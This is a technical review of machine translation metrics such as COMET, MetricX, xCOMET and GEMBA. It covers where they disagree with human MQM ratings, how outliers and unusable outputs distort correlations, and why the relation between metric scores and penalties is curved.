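A developer can raise a system's metric score without improving its translations only if the metric misses something that raters notice. Researchers look for what metrics miss with challenge sets, which typically pair a good translation with one that contains a known error. A metric passes an item if it scores the good translation higher.

Passing this test is easier than agreeing with human ratings, because a metric only has to score the correct translation above the wrong one, by any margin. A reversed instruction typically adds 5 points to an MQM penalty. A metric that lowers its score by 0.001 for the same error passes the test, but any smooth function that converts its scores into penalties will give the two translations almost the same penalty.

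### Names, numbers and negation

Because COMET averages token embeddings, one wrong token has little weight. In a sentence of 25 tokens, replacing one token moves the average by 1/25 of the distance between the old and new embeddings, apart from any effect on neighbouring words. That distance also tends to be small between two surnames or two numbers, because they occur in similar contexts. A human rater can mark a wrong dose as a major error however long the sentence is. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) gives a similar explanation for English–Korean translation, where BLEU and COMET scores failed to reflect how well systems had translated names.

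*Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics based on a Challenge Set* (Avramidis and Macketanz, 2022) tested metrics on about 20,000 items from real translation systems. Each item had one correct translation as the reference, and the test was whether a metric scored another correct translation above an incorrect one. On names and terminology, the metrics did so 67 percent of the time for German–English and 59 percent for English–German, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For German–English, COMET-22 reached 70 percent and BLEURT-20 reached 68. The metrics were also weak on units of measurement.

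Negation had the highest average in both directions, at 86 percent. A negation is often a single word too, so the number of changed words can't fully explain the differences between categories. "Not" is common and reverses the meaning of a sentence, so encoders probably learn to adjust the embeddings of the words around it. Replacing one surname with another has little effect on the embeddings of the other words.

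Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found the same contrast by damaging the reference instead of the translation. They took 705 English segments with translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and scored each translation against both a clean and a damaged reference. When the damaged reference contained the wrong names, xCOMET gave the translation a higher score than with the clean reference 27 percent of the time, and MetricX-24 did so 23 percent of the time. When a negation was added or removed, the figures were 7 and 4 percent.

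The figures for xCOMET and MetricX-24 may overstate the problem with names. chrF scored 98 percent of the translations higher with the wrong names, by 43 points on average. Changing only a name can't bring a reference's character strings that much closer to the translation's, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps because Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 produce the altered references.

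Learned metrics can also miss small changes of meaning in specialist texts. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that neural metrics clearly outperformed word-overlap metrics but detected omissions and meaning-changing substitutions inconsistently. MetricX-24 performed best overall but still had important blind spots.

### Errors that appear only in context

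MQM raters read each segment in its document, but most metrics score one segment at a time. A switch from formal to informal address, or a pronoun with the wrong gender, can look acceptable in isolation.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, manually compares metric scores with human ratings and finds that they agree in most cases. In one exception, a literal translation got a very low human rating but much higher metric scores than expected, because the sentence was about a purse and made little sense without that context. The metrics were also less reliable at assessing register and coherence across a paragraph, and they tended to score literal translations too high. The comparison doesn't show how common these errors are.

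Scoring whole paragraphs gives a metric some of the missing context. SEGALE-QE, a 2025 WMT entry, instead split long texts into sentences and matched them with the source. It then averaged MetricX scores over the sentences, with a penalty of 25 for each missing or added sentence. Lavie and colleagues report a segment-level accuracy of 0.509 for this method and 0.530 for MetricX-25. The difference may be due to lost context or to mistakes in matching the sentences. WMT made evaluation in context a primary focus of its 2026 task.

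### Wrong references and different references

Human references often contain errors. Kim and colleagues examined WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024, in which raters had scored the references along with the machine translations. The raters marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of reference segments, depending on the dataset. A human reference ranked first in five of six datasets from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. In the 2024 English–German data, the two references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

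The table shows how damaging the reference in different ways affected scores for the same translations. The "higher" columns give the share of translations that scored higher with the damaged reference, and the last column gives the average loss in MetricX-24 points, on a 25-point scale.

| Damage to the reference | xCOMET, higher | MetricX-24, higher | MetricX-24, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
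| Typing errors | 2% | 1% | 8.10 |
| Fragments left in the source language | 1% | 1% | 9.56 |
| Translation into a third language | 12% | 14% | 0.78 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring sentence | 4% | 4% | 7.11 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 3% | 0% | 7.23 |
| Negation added or removed | 7% | 4% | 1.16 |
| Names replaced | 27% | 23% | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues count a metric as robust if it scores the translation higher with the clean reference than with the altered one. By that standard, MetricX-24 does very well on typing errors. But the translation hasn't changed, and a rater who judged it against the source would give it the same score. If the goal is to predict human scores, a loss of 8 points because the reference contains typing errors is a large mistake. References in a third language caused the smallest average loss, presumably because a multilingual encoder gives sentences with the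 same meaning similar embeddings in any language.

The choice between correct references can also change the score. Zouhar and colleagues scored English–German systems against the usual references and then against heavily paraphrased ones. COMET's scores fell sharply, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). A function fitted with ordinary references would therefore underestimate every system when used with freer references.

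### Idioms, slang and poetry

Good translations of idioms and slang often share few words with the source or the reference. To test metrics on such texts, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, collected social media posts, texts full of cultural references, poems and literary prose in Chinese and English. Ten systems translated 753 source texts, and at least two trained annotators scored each translation on a five-point scale. These are some of the segment-level Pearson correlations with the human scores:

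| | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.301 | 0.370 |
| BLEURT | 0.454 | 0.285 |
| COMET | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| xCOMET | 0.293 | 0.311 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 0.317 | 0.415 |
| CometKiwi | 0.386 | 0.378 |
| GEMBA-DA, a prompted judge | 0.701 | 0.684 |

xCOMET, one of the strongest metrics on the 2024 English–German data, did no better here than BLEU. GEMBA-DA did far better than any learned metric, although it had no reference. Its lead is much smaller in pairwise accuracy, where it reached 0.591 and 0.567 against COMET's 0.565 in both directions.

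The data may make agreement look better than it would be in ordinary use. Tian and colleagues had source texts rescored if the annotators' scores correlated below 0.7, and discarded those on which the annotators still disagreed. Most references began as translations by Gemini 3.0 Pro, and annotators edited only 29 percent of all references. Metrics that use these references could therefore favour translations by similar models.

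### What metrics learn from their training ratings

Random mistakes in training ratings do limited harm, because a metric learns to predict average ratings, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out if there are enough of them. Consistent patterns in the ratings do more harm, because the metric learns them along with translation quality. Zouhar and colleagues found a rank agreement of only about 0.3 between ESA raters, but noted that the effect of poor ratings on learned metrics was still unknown.

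Average DA scores in WMT's data range from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, on a scale of 0 to 1. A metric can therefore lower its average error by using cues to the language pair. To show that COMET learns such cues, Zouhar and colleagues retrained it with the year of the data written in front of each translation. Training scores averaged 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. When they then put different years in front of the same test translations, the average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". Nobody labels translations this way in practice, but the typical vocabulary of a subject area could have a similar effect.

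Gender can also affect metric scores when it has no bearing on translation quality. GAMBIT+, a challenge set that Lavie and colleagues describe, uses English, Turkish and Finnish texts that mention an occupation without specifying the person's gender. Each text has two translations in each of 11 languages, identical except that one is masculine and the other feminine. All the metrics tested gave the two versions significantly different scores. Most scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

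After normalisation, the average gap was below 4 percent for several COMET variants that also take other translations or examples as input, and over 70 percent for rankedCOMET. Ranking can turn a tiny difference in COMET's score into a large one, so rankedCOMET's figure probably exaggerates COMET's own bias.

The SSA-MTE challenge set covers languages with little training data. It contains 12,768 human scores for how well translations preserve meaning, in 11 language pairs that involve African languages. Most metrics had rank correlations below 0.4 with these scores, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa the correlations were around 0.1. MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry, did about as well as chrF.

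### Fluent text, empty text and the wrong language

Metrics can give high scores to fluent text that is unrelated to the source. The CoDrift challenge set contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. The additions vary in length and in how closely their topic matches the source. CometKiwi and MetricX often scored these translations highly.

Zouhar and colleagues measured the effect of fluency more directly by replacing a system's English–German output with unrelated German sentences. COMET-22 gave these an average score of 0.373, compared with 0.837 for the real translations. Shuffling the words in the unrelated sentences lowered their average to 0.244, although neither version conveyed the source's meaning. For Chinese–English, the unshuffled and shuffled averages were almost equal, at 0.350 and 0.347, so the effect varies between language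 pairs.

CometKiwi gave empty translations an average score of 0.335 for English–German and 0.537 for German–English. In German–English, they scored higher than fluent but unrelated sentences, which averaged 0.447. For 8 of the 550 segments in that direction, CometKiwi scored an empty line above the system's actual translation.

Translations into the wrong language can score much higher still. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Ukrainian translations with Russian translations of the same English text, COMET-22's average fell only from 0.832 to 0.807. Chinese translations in the same test got 0.540. CometKiwi has no reference to show which language the translation should be in, so it can't detect the error. Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking the language automatically and setting the scores of empty and wrong-language output to 0 before averaging.

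Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether numerical precision affects COMET. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers left its English–German results unchanged and roughly halved the time on a graphics card. But with 8-bit numbers, the average score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, while the segment-level rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.274 to 0.109. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the translations had improved. Such settings are easy to record, but 50 of the 417 papers the team checked did not specify which COMET model they had used.

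### Adding information about errors

Word-overlap metrics react strongly to a wrong name or number, so one possible remedy is to combine them with a learned metric. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, tried this in three ways: averaging the scores of BLEU, chrF and COMET, giving COMET's network the BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs, and adding word-level tags.

Glushkova and colleagues made the tags by aligning the translation with the reference, using the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other. They tagged each token OK if it needed no edit and BAD otherwise. COMET then learned an embedding for each tag and combined it with the token's embedding. For comparison, they also retrained COMET on data in which 40 percent of the examples were synthetic and contained errors such as wrong names and numbers.

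Ordinary COMET had an average segment-level rank correlation of 0.321 with expert MQM ratings from 2022. Averaging the three metrics lowered it to 0.317. The extra inputs raised it to 0.323, the synthetic errors to 0.322 and the tags to 0.334. The tags helped most, but the gain was small, perhaps partly because a correct synonym gets the tag BAD just as a wrong name does.

The remedies perform differently on ACES, a challenge set with 68 kinds of translation problem. A metric scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it orders every pair correctly.

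| Type of error | chrF | COMET | COMET with synthetic errors | COMET with word tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 0.644 | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.427 |
| Omitted content | 0.784 | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.666 |
| Mistranslation | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.255 | 0.189 |
| Wrong language | 0.693 | 0.071 | 0.159 | 0.087 |

COMET's 0.186 for mistranslations means it ordered about 59 percent of the pairs correctly. The synthetic errors helped more here than the tags, although they barely changed agreement with the expert ratings. A metric can thus improve considerably on a challenge set without agreeing much more closely with human scores, probably because many of the set's errors are uncommon in ordinary translations.

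Language models can list translation errors, but a list doesn't necessarily produce a better score. On Tian and colleagues' data, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a model to identify errors, had correlations of 0.560 and 0.582, well below those of GEMBA-DA, which prompts it for an overall score. A misunderstood idiom can spoil a whole sentence, so there may be no specific words to mark. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters produce a score, an error list and a corrected translation in one response. They report strong agreement with human ratings for whole systems, but this doesn't show how well the scores work for single segments.

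Tian and colleagues' own method, RATE, lets a language model look up unfamiliar expressions online and compare a translation with others it has already scored. It reached correlations of 0.745 for Chinese–English and 0.653 for English–Chinese. But on ordinary English–German data from 2023, its correlation was 0.389, below COMET's 0.432 and far below MetricX-23's 0.585. Looking up slang evidently makes the scores more accurate when slang is the problem, but not in general.

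The 2025 WMT round also tested whether models can find the errors that raters mark. Lavie and colleagues scored each entry by F1, which combines the share of the entry's marked characters that were correct with the share of the raters' marks that it found. Entries got half credit for marking the right location with the wrong severity. Juraska and colleagues trained GemSpanEval to predict error spans, their categories and their severity. It had the highest average F1 of the automatic entries, at 13.5 percent, but found only about 11 percent of what the raters had marked. The largest xCOMET model averaged 12.6 percent.

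A second human rater averaged 47.5 percent on the language pairs with two sets of ratings. The second rater reached 93.4 percent for English–Maasai, where raters often marked an entire segment as wrong, but only 12.3 percent for English–Chinese, not far above the best automatic entry's 8.9 percent.

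## Segments with the worst possible score

A metric may be off by 5 penalty points when it misses a wrong name and by 25 when it misses an unusable translation. Unusable translations are rare, but a few can outweigh hundreds of ordinary sentences in the Pearson correlation, because a segment's influence on the correlation grows with its distance from the average.

### Many perfect translations and a long tail

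Many translations have an MQM penalty of zero, which means that raters marked no errors. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) counted these translations in WMT's ratings from 2022 and 2023. Their share ranged from 19.1 percent for Chinese–English in 2023 to 63.2 percent for chat messages translated into English in 2022. In every dataset, at least 52.6 percent of the translations had a penalty below 5, so they had no major errors. For English–German, the share of perfect translations fell from 51.5 percent in 2022 to 25.4 percent in 2023, probably partly because the 2023 segments were whole paragraphs, which are more likely to contain a mistake.

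Penalties above zero are sparser, and some ranges of the scale contain no translations. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) therefore sorts the 2022 penalties into 250 groups of equal size.

On the scale of Freitag and colleagues, a segment gets the maximum penalty of 25 if it has five major errors or is marked as a non-translation. Under the guidelines in *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a segment marked as a non-translation gets no other marks. Freitag and colleagues' breakdown of the average penalty by error category shows that non-translations are rare. In the 2020 English–German data, they contributed 0.083 points to the machine systems' average of 2.408. Each one counts 25 points, so raters used the mark for 0.083/25 ≈ 0.33 percent of machine translations, or one in 300. The rate was about one in 1,000 for Chinese–English, although those translations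 were worse on average, and about one in 8,000 for human translations into German. The share of segments at the maximum is somewhat higher than these rates, because segments with five major errors also get 25.

Saldías and colleagues used a single rater's scores for each English–German correlation, which typically included two or three non-translations. If three raters' scores are averaged, a segment that gets 25, 6 and 5 ends up with 12, and a segment scores 25 only if all three raters give it 25.

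Other versions of MQM have no maximum penalty. In the 2024 English–German data, the worst translation has a penalty of 100, four times the penalty for a non-translation. The 2022 English–Russian ratings, which the translation company Unbabel produced, start at 100 for a perfect translation and have no lower limit.

### How a few segments change a correlation

A good metric should correlate negatively with MQM penalties. If four translations have metric scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 and penalties of 1, 3, 1 and 3, the correlation is 0, because the metric score gives no information about the penalty. Adding an unusable translation with a metric score of 0.6 and a penalty of 25 changes the correlation to −0.91. That looks excellent, but the metric's scores still don't distinguish a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 3.

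A single segment with the worst possible score can also reverse the sign of the correlation. If four translations have metric scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is –1. Adding a fifth translation with a metric score of 0.9 and a penalty of 25 changes the correlation to +0.42, even though the metric still ranks the first four correctly.

A single segment has less influence in a longer list. Suppose 700 ordinary segments have penalties with a standard deviation of 3, metric scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.35 after the usual change of sign. Adding three segments with penalties 23 points above the average raises the correlation to 0.42 if the metric scores them 0.4 below its average, but lowers it to 0.31 if the metric gives them average scores.

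The line that converts metric scores into penalties also changes. For the 700 ordinary segments, a drop of 0.1 in the metric score predicts 1.05 more penalty points. When the three bad segments are included and the metric correctly scores them low, the same drop predicts 1.35 more points. A system that produces three such segments would therefore need a different line from a system that produces none, even if the metric treated their ordinary segments alike. This could explain part of the variation in slope that Saldías and colleagues saw in their plots.

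These segments had a large influence in the 2024 English–German data. Raters marked only 39 non-translations, which accounted for about 3.5 percent of all penalty points. One of Dilanni and Deutsch's artificial detectors gave each of them 25 penalty points and every other translation 0. Its PDP was 0.459, compared with 0.443 for xCOMET, the best real metric. A perfect detector of awkward style, a category with nearly four times as many penalty points, reached only 0.201.

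So one metric can have a higher PDP than another only because it is better at finding a few dozen very bad translations. A user may want that, but it shows little about how well the metric scores ordinary translations.

### Random noise and a single extreme value

Dilanni and Deutsch also tested how different kinds of error affect the four segment-level statistics. They began with an imaginary perfect metric, whose scores equalled the expert scores, and then damaged its scores. For a statistic $\theta$, expert scores $Y$, damaged scores $X$ and randomly drawn scores $R$, they measured

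$$\frac{\theta(Y,Y)-\theta(Y,X)}{\theta(Y,Y)-\theta(Y,R)}$$

This is 0 if the damage has no effect and 1 if the damaged metric looks no better than guessing.

Pooled Pearson and PDP were the least affected when Dilanni and Deutsch added random noise to every score, and when they shifted all of one system's scores by the same amount. But these two statistics were the most affected when a single score was replaced with an extreme value, because the other two limit the influence of any one score. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this weakness less serious than sensitivity to random noise, because noise is always present, while researchers can find extreme values by inspecting the data and then clip them.

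The test exaggerates how much a single score can usually distort a correlation. With 10,000 translations and a standard deviation of 5 points, one metric score would have to be off by about 500 points to lower a perfect correlation to 0.71, and most metrics can't produce such a score. A small group of unusable translations is a more realistic problem. Inspecting their scores won't solve it, because the extreme penalties are correct.

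### Outlier systems

Most of the evidence about outliers in metric evaluation concerns whole systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the system-level results of WMT 2019, which used DA scores, so a good metric has a positive correlation. They measured how far each system's human score $s$ was from the median, in units of the typical distance:

$$z = \frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}(|s-\text{median}(s)|)}$$

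A system counted as an outlier if $z$ was above 2.5 or below –2.5. Medians suit this purpose better than the mean and standard deviation, which outliers distort. The table shows some correlations with and without the outliers. YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source instead of a reference.

| | English–German, all | without outliers | English–Russian, all | without outliers | Gujarati–English, all | without outliers |
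|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | –0.01 | –0.77 | 0.13 | –0.57 | 0.82 |

For English–German, YiSi-2 correctly gave a very poor system a low score, and its correlation of 0.92 depended entirely on the two outliers. When Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 systems at random, every metric's correlation was above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, which turned a weak positive correlation into a strong negative one.

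Leaving out the outlier also hides mistakes. Most metrics overrated the weak system in the Gujarati–English data, so their correlations improved without it. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They also chose the outliers by human score alone, because a system with an unusual combination of human and metric scores may be one that the metric scored wrongly.

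These results don't carry over directly to segments, because one outlier can dominate a list of 10 to 22 systems more easily than a list of hundreds or thousands of segments. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on single segments in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, using 2,604 translations from English into six Indian languages. Removing 28 outliers lowered COMET's correlation with ratings of meaning from 0.267 to 0.255 and BLEURT's from 0.291 to 0.289. GPT-4.1's, when prompted in English, fell further, from 0.274 to 0.241. But the raters used a five-point scale, so the worst and best translations could differ by only four points. Removing outliers could change the correlations more with MQM scores, which have a long tail.

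A few very low scores can also distort averages. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares three language models' translations of ten passages from each of two works by the ancient physician Galen, one of which had not been translated before. On an MQM scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is best, ChatGPT's translation of one passage from the previously untranslated work scored 0, Claude's scored 21.8 and Gemini's scored 65.8. Without that passage and one other that was translated very badly, the two works' MQM averages were less than 4 points apart, but the automatic metrics still showed a large gap. A function that converted metric averages into MQM averages for all twenty passages would therefore be wrong for the remaining eighteen.

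### How metrics score unusable output

Raters give the maximum penalty of 25 points to many kinds of failure, including empty output, gibberish and fluent text on another subject. A metric may treat these very differently. For *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) created artificial failures, labelled most of them with a penalty of 25, and added some to the training data. The table shows how often the reference-based metric scored a failure worse than the ordinary translation it was paired with.

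| Artificial translation | Trained on MQM ratings only | With DA ratings added | With DA ratings and artificial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51% | 54% | 97% |
| Random words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81% | 92% | 99% |
| Part of the text missing | 69% | 82% | 96% |
| Same text twice | 88% | 100% | 99% |

Without artificial examples, the metric did little better than guessing on empty translations, but a small number of examples corrected this. In the second training stage, Juraska and colleagues added only one artificial example of each kind for every 5,000 ordinary ones.

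As with other challenge sets, a metric can pass this test without giving the failures close to 25 points. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) compared metrics' scores for bad output with the range of scores each metric gave that year's WMT systems, using *MSLC25*, a challenge set from the National Research Council Canada. MetricX-25 generally put empty Japanese–Chinese translations in the middle of its range, even though its training data included artificial failures. mr7.2.1, a prompted language model, gave most empty translations very low scores but put some in the top half of its range when the missing text was a full segment.

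Knowles and colleagues also tested six deliberately weak Japanese–Chinese systems, made by saving translation models early in training. The worst system's output was almost entirely unreadable. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and a metric called UvA-MT all had trouble ranking the weakest systems, and UvA-MT scored the worst one about as high as the good systems submitted to WMT. UvA-MT measures the probability a language model assigns to the words of the translation, so it may reward repetition, which is easy to predict and common in the output of barely trained models. The metrics scored whole documents from the weak systems but shorter segments from the others, so the comparison is not exact.

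A third test compared two versions of translations that should have been in Chinese, one entirely in English and the other a mixture of English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT scored the English version higher for 17 of 18 segments and MetricX-25 for 16, while mr7.2.1 always scored the mixture higher. Knowles and colleagues leave open how a metric should score mixed text, but it is odd to score a version with no Chinese above one with some. The sample is tiny, though each metric was very consistent.

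Severe errors can also raise a metric's score in more ordinary translations. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that 29.36 percent of the social media translations in a validation set were poor but rated as good by xCOMET. Scores rose with the severity of the errors, by 30.8 percent for xCOMET and 7.0 percent for CometKiwi. The paper attributes this to literal translations, which stay close to the source's wording but can badly distort slang and cultural references. On such texts, many bad segments act like the fifth translation in the second example above.

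### Clipping, removal, ranking and separate detection

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every penalty above a limit with the limit itself. *MQM-APE* (2024), which scores the errors that a language model lists, uses

$$\text{score} = \max(-25,\ -25N_{\text{critical}} - 5N_{\text{major}} - N_{\text{minor}})$$

where each $N$ is the number of errors of that severity. This prevents a long paragraph with a penalty of 100 from dominating the results, but it has no effect on the two small examples above, whose worst penalty is already 25. A limit of 5 would change the second correlation from +0.42 to –0.08. The first would only weaken from –0.91 to –0.73, because the metric score of 0.6 is still far from the others. So low a limit also treats gibberish as no worse than a single major error, and a function fitted to clipped penalties will underestimate the true average.

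Removing outliers is harder to justify, and Mathur and colleagues' rule can fail on MQM data. More than half of the English–German penalties from 2022 are 0, so both the median and the median distance from it are 0. Every translation with even a minor error would count as an outlier.

Agrawal and colleagues computed rank correlations between metric scores and expert ratings among translations of the same source, using English–German data from 2023. When they removed all translations with major errors, COMET's correlation fell from 0.461 to 0.202 and GEMBA-MQM's from 0.462 to 0.368. Some loss is inevitable because the remaining penalties are close together and often tied, but COMET's agreement with the experts evidently depended heavily on translations with major errors.

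Rank statistics keep every segment but ignore the size of the differences. Kendall's rank correlation, which uses only the order of each pair, goes from 0 to 0.50 in the first example and from 1 to 0.32 in the second, after the change of sign. The second result at least keeps the correct sign. In a list of $n$ translations, one translation belongs to only $2/n$ of the pairs, so its influence soon becomes negligible as $n$ grows. But this also means that very bad translations hardly affect the result. The perfect detector of non-translations, which had the high PDP, reached a pairwise accuracy of only 0.431, compared with 0.429 for tying every pair.

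Using a separate program to detect unusable or dangerous translations, and the metric to score the rest, avoids this trade-off. Simple checks can find empty output and most text in the wrong language, but errors of meaning are much harder to detect. In 2021, WMT ran a task on detecting critical errors, which have consequences for health, safety, money or legal matters. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), the best system for English–German had a Matthews correlation of only 0.55 with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) also treats critical errors as a separate task, and argues that people must continue to oversee the results.

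The most dangerous translations don't always get the highest penalties. A missing "not" in a dosage instruction may count as a single major error worth 5 points, while a garbled but harmless caption gets 25. Freitag and colleagues left out a separate "critical" severity because whether an error is critical often depends on the context. A detector trained to find 25-point segments could therefore miss some of the errors that matter most to users.

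A detector can still make calibration more accurate. If it gives a segment a probability $p$ of being unusable, and usable segments with metric score $m$ have an average penalty of $g(m)$, the expected penalty is

$$25p + (1-p)\,g(m)$$

With $g(m) = 2$, a segment with $p = 0.6$ has an expected penalty of 15.8, and one with $p = 0.001$ has an expected penalty of 2.02. Using the metric score alone, we would predict nearly the same penalty for both. It is hard to check whether the detector's probabilities are right, because at the 2020 rate of one non-translation in 300, a system's English–German test set of 1,418 segments contains only about five non-translations.

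## Why the relation between metric score and human score is curved

Even without unusable translations, the relation between metric scores and MQM penalties would not be a straight line. Saldías and colleagues called the relation between COMET scores and penalties "noisy and non-linear". Noise means that translations with the same metric score get different penalties. Non-linearity means that a drop of 0.1 in the metric score corresponds to more penalty points in one part of the range than in another. A better conversion function can correct for the non-linearity but not for the noise.

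Suppose a metric gives four translations scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and human raters give them penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25. The metric ranks them perfectly, but the Pearson correlation is –0.87 instead of –1. The best straight line predicts penalties of –4.1, 3.8, 11.7 and 19.6, which gives the flawless translation an impossible negative penalty and more than doubles the penalty of the third. A curved relation can therefore make a straight-line conversion quite wrong while lowering the correlation only a little.

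To separate the two effects, let $g(m)$ be the average human score of all translations with metric score $m$. The correlation is then a product:

$$\text{corr}(m,h) = \text{corr}(m,\,g(m)) \times \text{corr}(g(m),\,h)$$

This holds because the human scores' deviations from $g(m)$ average out to zero at every metric score, so they add nothing to the covariance. The factor $\text{corr}(m, g(m))$ is 1 or –1 if $g$ is a straight line, and closer to 0 the more $g$ bends. The factor $\text{corr}(g(m), h)$ is 1 if there are no deviations. In the example, the factors are –0.87 and 1.

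Many real translations have a penalty of zero, so the curve lowers the correlation more than the example of four evenly spaced points suggests. Suppose half of the translations in a test set have a penalty of 0, 25 percent have 1, 15 percent have 5, 8 percent have 10 and 2 percent have 25. The average is 2.3, close to the 2.4 of the machine systems in the 2020 English–German data. A metric with evenly spread scores that never ranked a worse translation above a better one would have a correlation of only 0.69 with the penalties, after the usual change of sign.

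COMET's average correlation for English–German in the 2022 study was 0.349. If the curve lowered COMET's correlation by the same factor as it lowers this imaginary metric's, the best possible conversion function would raise it to 0.349/0.69 ≈ 0.51. That would still leave about three quarters of the variance in penalties unexplained, so the loose agreement must come mostly from scatter around the curve.

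Agrawal and colleagues provide a rough check on real data. They computed both the Pearson correlation and Spearman's rank correlation for English–German translations from 2023. Spearman's correlation replaces every score with its rank, so a curve doesn't affect it.

| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.432 | 0.578 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.484 | 0.618 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.585 | 0.682 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.502 | 0.614 |
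| xCOMET-XL | 0.680 | 0.713 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| chrF | 0.232 | 0.262 |

COMET and BLEURT-20, which were trained on DA ratings but not on MQM, gain the most when correlation is computed on ranks. The two xCOMET models, which were also trained on MQM, gain very little. However, MetricX-23 was trained on MQM too and still gains 0.10, and ranks also limit the influence of extreme penalties, so the difference between the columns does not measure curvature alone. COMET's rank correlation is still only 0.578, and the remaining gap to 1 is much larger than its gain over the Pearson correlation.

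When Agrawal and colleagues compared only translations of the same source, COMET's Pearson correlation was the higher of the two (0.513 against 0.461). One likely reason is that translations of one source usually cover only part of the quality range, and the curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch.

### Where the curve comes from

The relation is curved partly because each major error adds 5 penalty points, however many there are already, while an overall score can't go below 0. Suppose a score starts at 100 and each major error removes a third of what remains. The scores for zero to five errors are then 100, 67, 44, 30, 20 and 13, while the penalties are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The first error lowers the score by 33 and the fifth by 7, although each adds the same penalty.

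Metrics do seem to respond less reliably to further errors in a translation that is already bad. In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz damaged translations automatically, for example by deleting a random word or swapping two words, and checked whether metrics scored the damaged version lower. For English–German, the metrics were most accurate on good translations, and their accuracy fell almost linearly as quality fell. The test measured only whether the score dropped, not by how much, so the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

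Adding up penalties may not match experts' impressions either. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025) argue in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* that a linear penalty scale departs from those impressions as text length changes, though they deal with samples of 1,000 words or more, not single segments.

Another cause is the narrow range of scores that metrics produce in practice. *IndicMT Eval* reported in 2022 that most metrics' scores fell within a small part of their scale, even for Tamil, where the human scores covered the whole range. In a test by Zouhar and colleagues, COMET-22 gave a real system's English–Chinese translations an average of 0.862 and empty translations 0.392, so even a complete failure lowered the score by only about half of the scale.

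The relation curves when a metric compresses one part of the quality range more than another. If it compresses the whole range evenly, the relation stays straight, and linear rescaling can correct the narrow range. Knowles and colleagues compared good systems submitted to WMT 2025 with their own deliberately weak Japanese–Chinese systems. They found that COMET-22 and some other metrics sco​red the good systems within a very small part of the metric's range and spread the weak ones over a much wider part. chrF divided its range more evenly between the two groups.

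In the translations of Galen, COMET scores are instead severely compressed at the bad end. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* reports that the passage experts scored 0 out of 100 got 73.3 out of 100 from COMET. Translations of Galen's easier, expository work averaged 95.2 with the experts and 80.1 with COMET. A difference of about 95 points in the expert scores thus corresponded to a difference of about 7 in the COMET scores. The Galen and Japanese–Chinese results probably differ because the weakest Japanese–Chinese systems produced gibberish, whereas the failed Galen passages were English prose with the wrong names for minerals and plants. The shape of the curve therefore depends on what kind of bad translation a test set contains.

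Training on DA and testing on MQM bends the relation further. For MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues converted DA ratings to the MQM scale linearly, so that 100 became 0 and 0 became 25. A linear conversion can match the ends of the two scales but not the way scores are spread between them. It turns DA ratings of 80 and 90 into penalties of 5 and 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues note that DA raters often gave the systems of 2023 scores between 80 and 90, but in the MQM data from that year, experts found no errors in 19 to 51 percent of translations.

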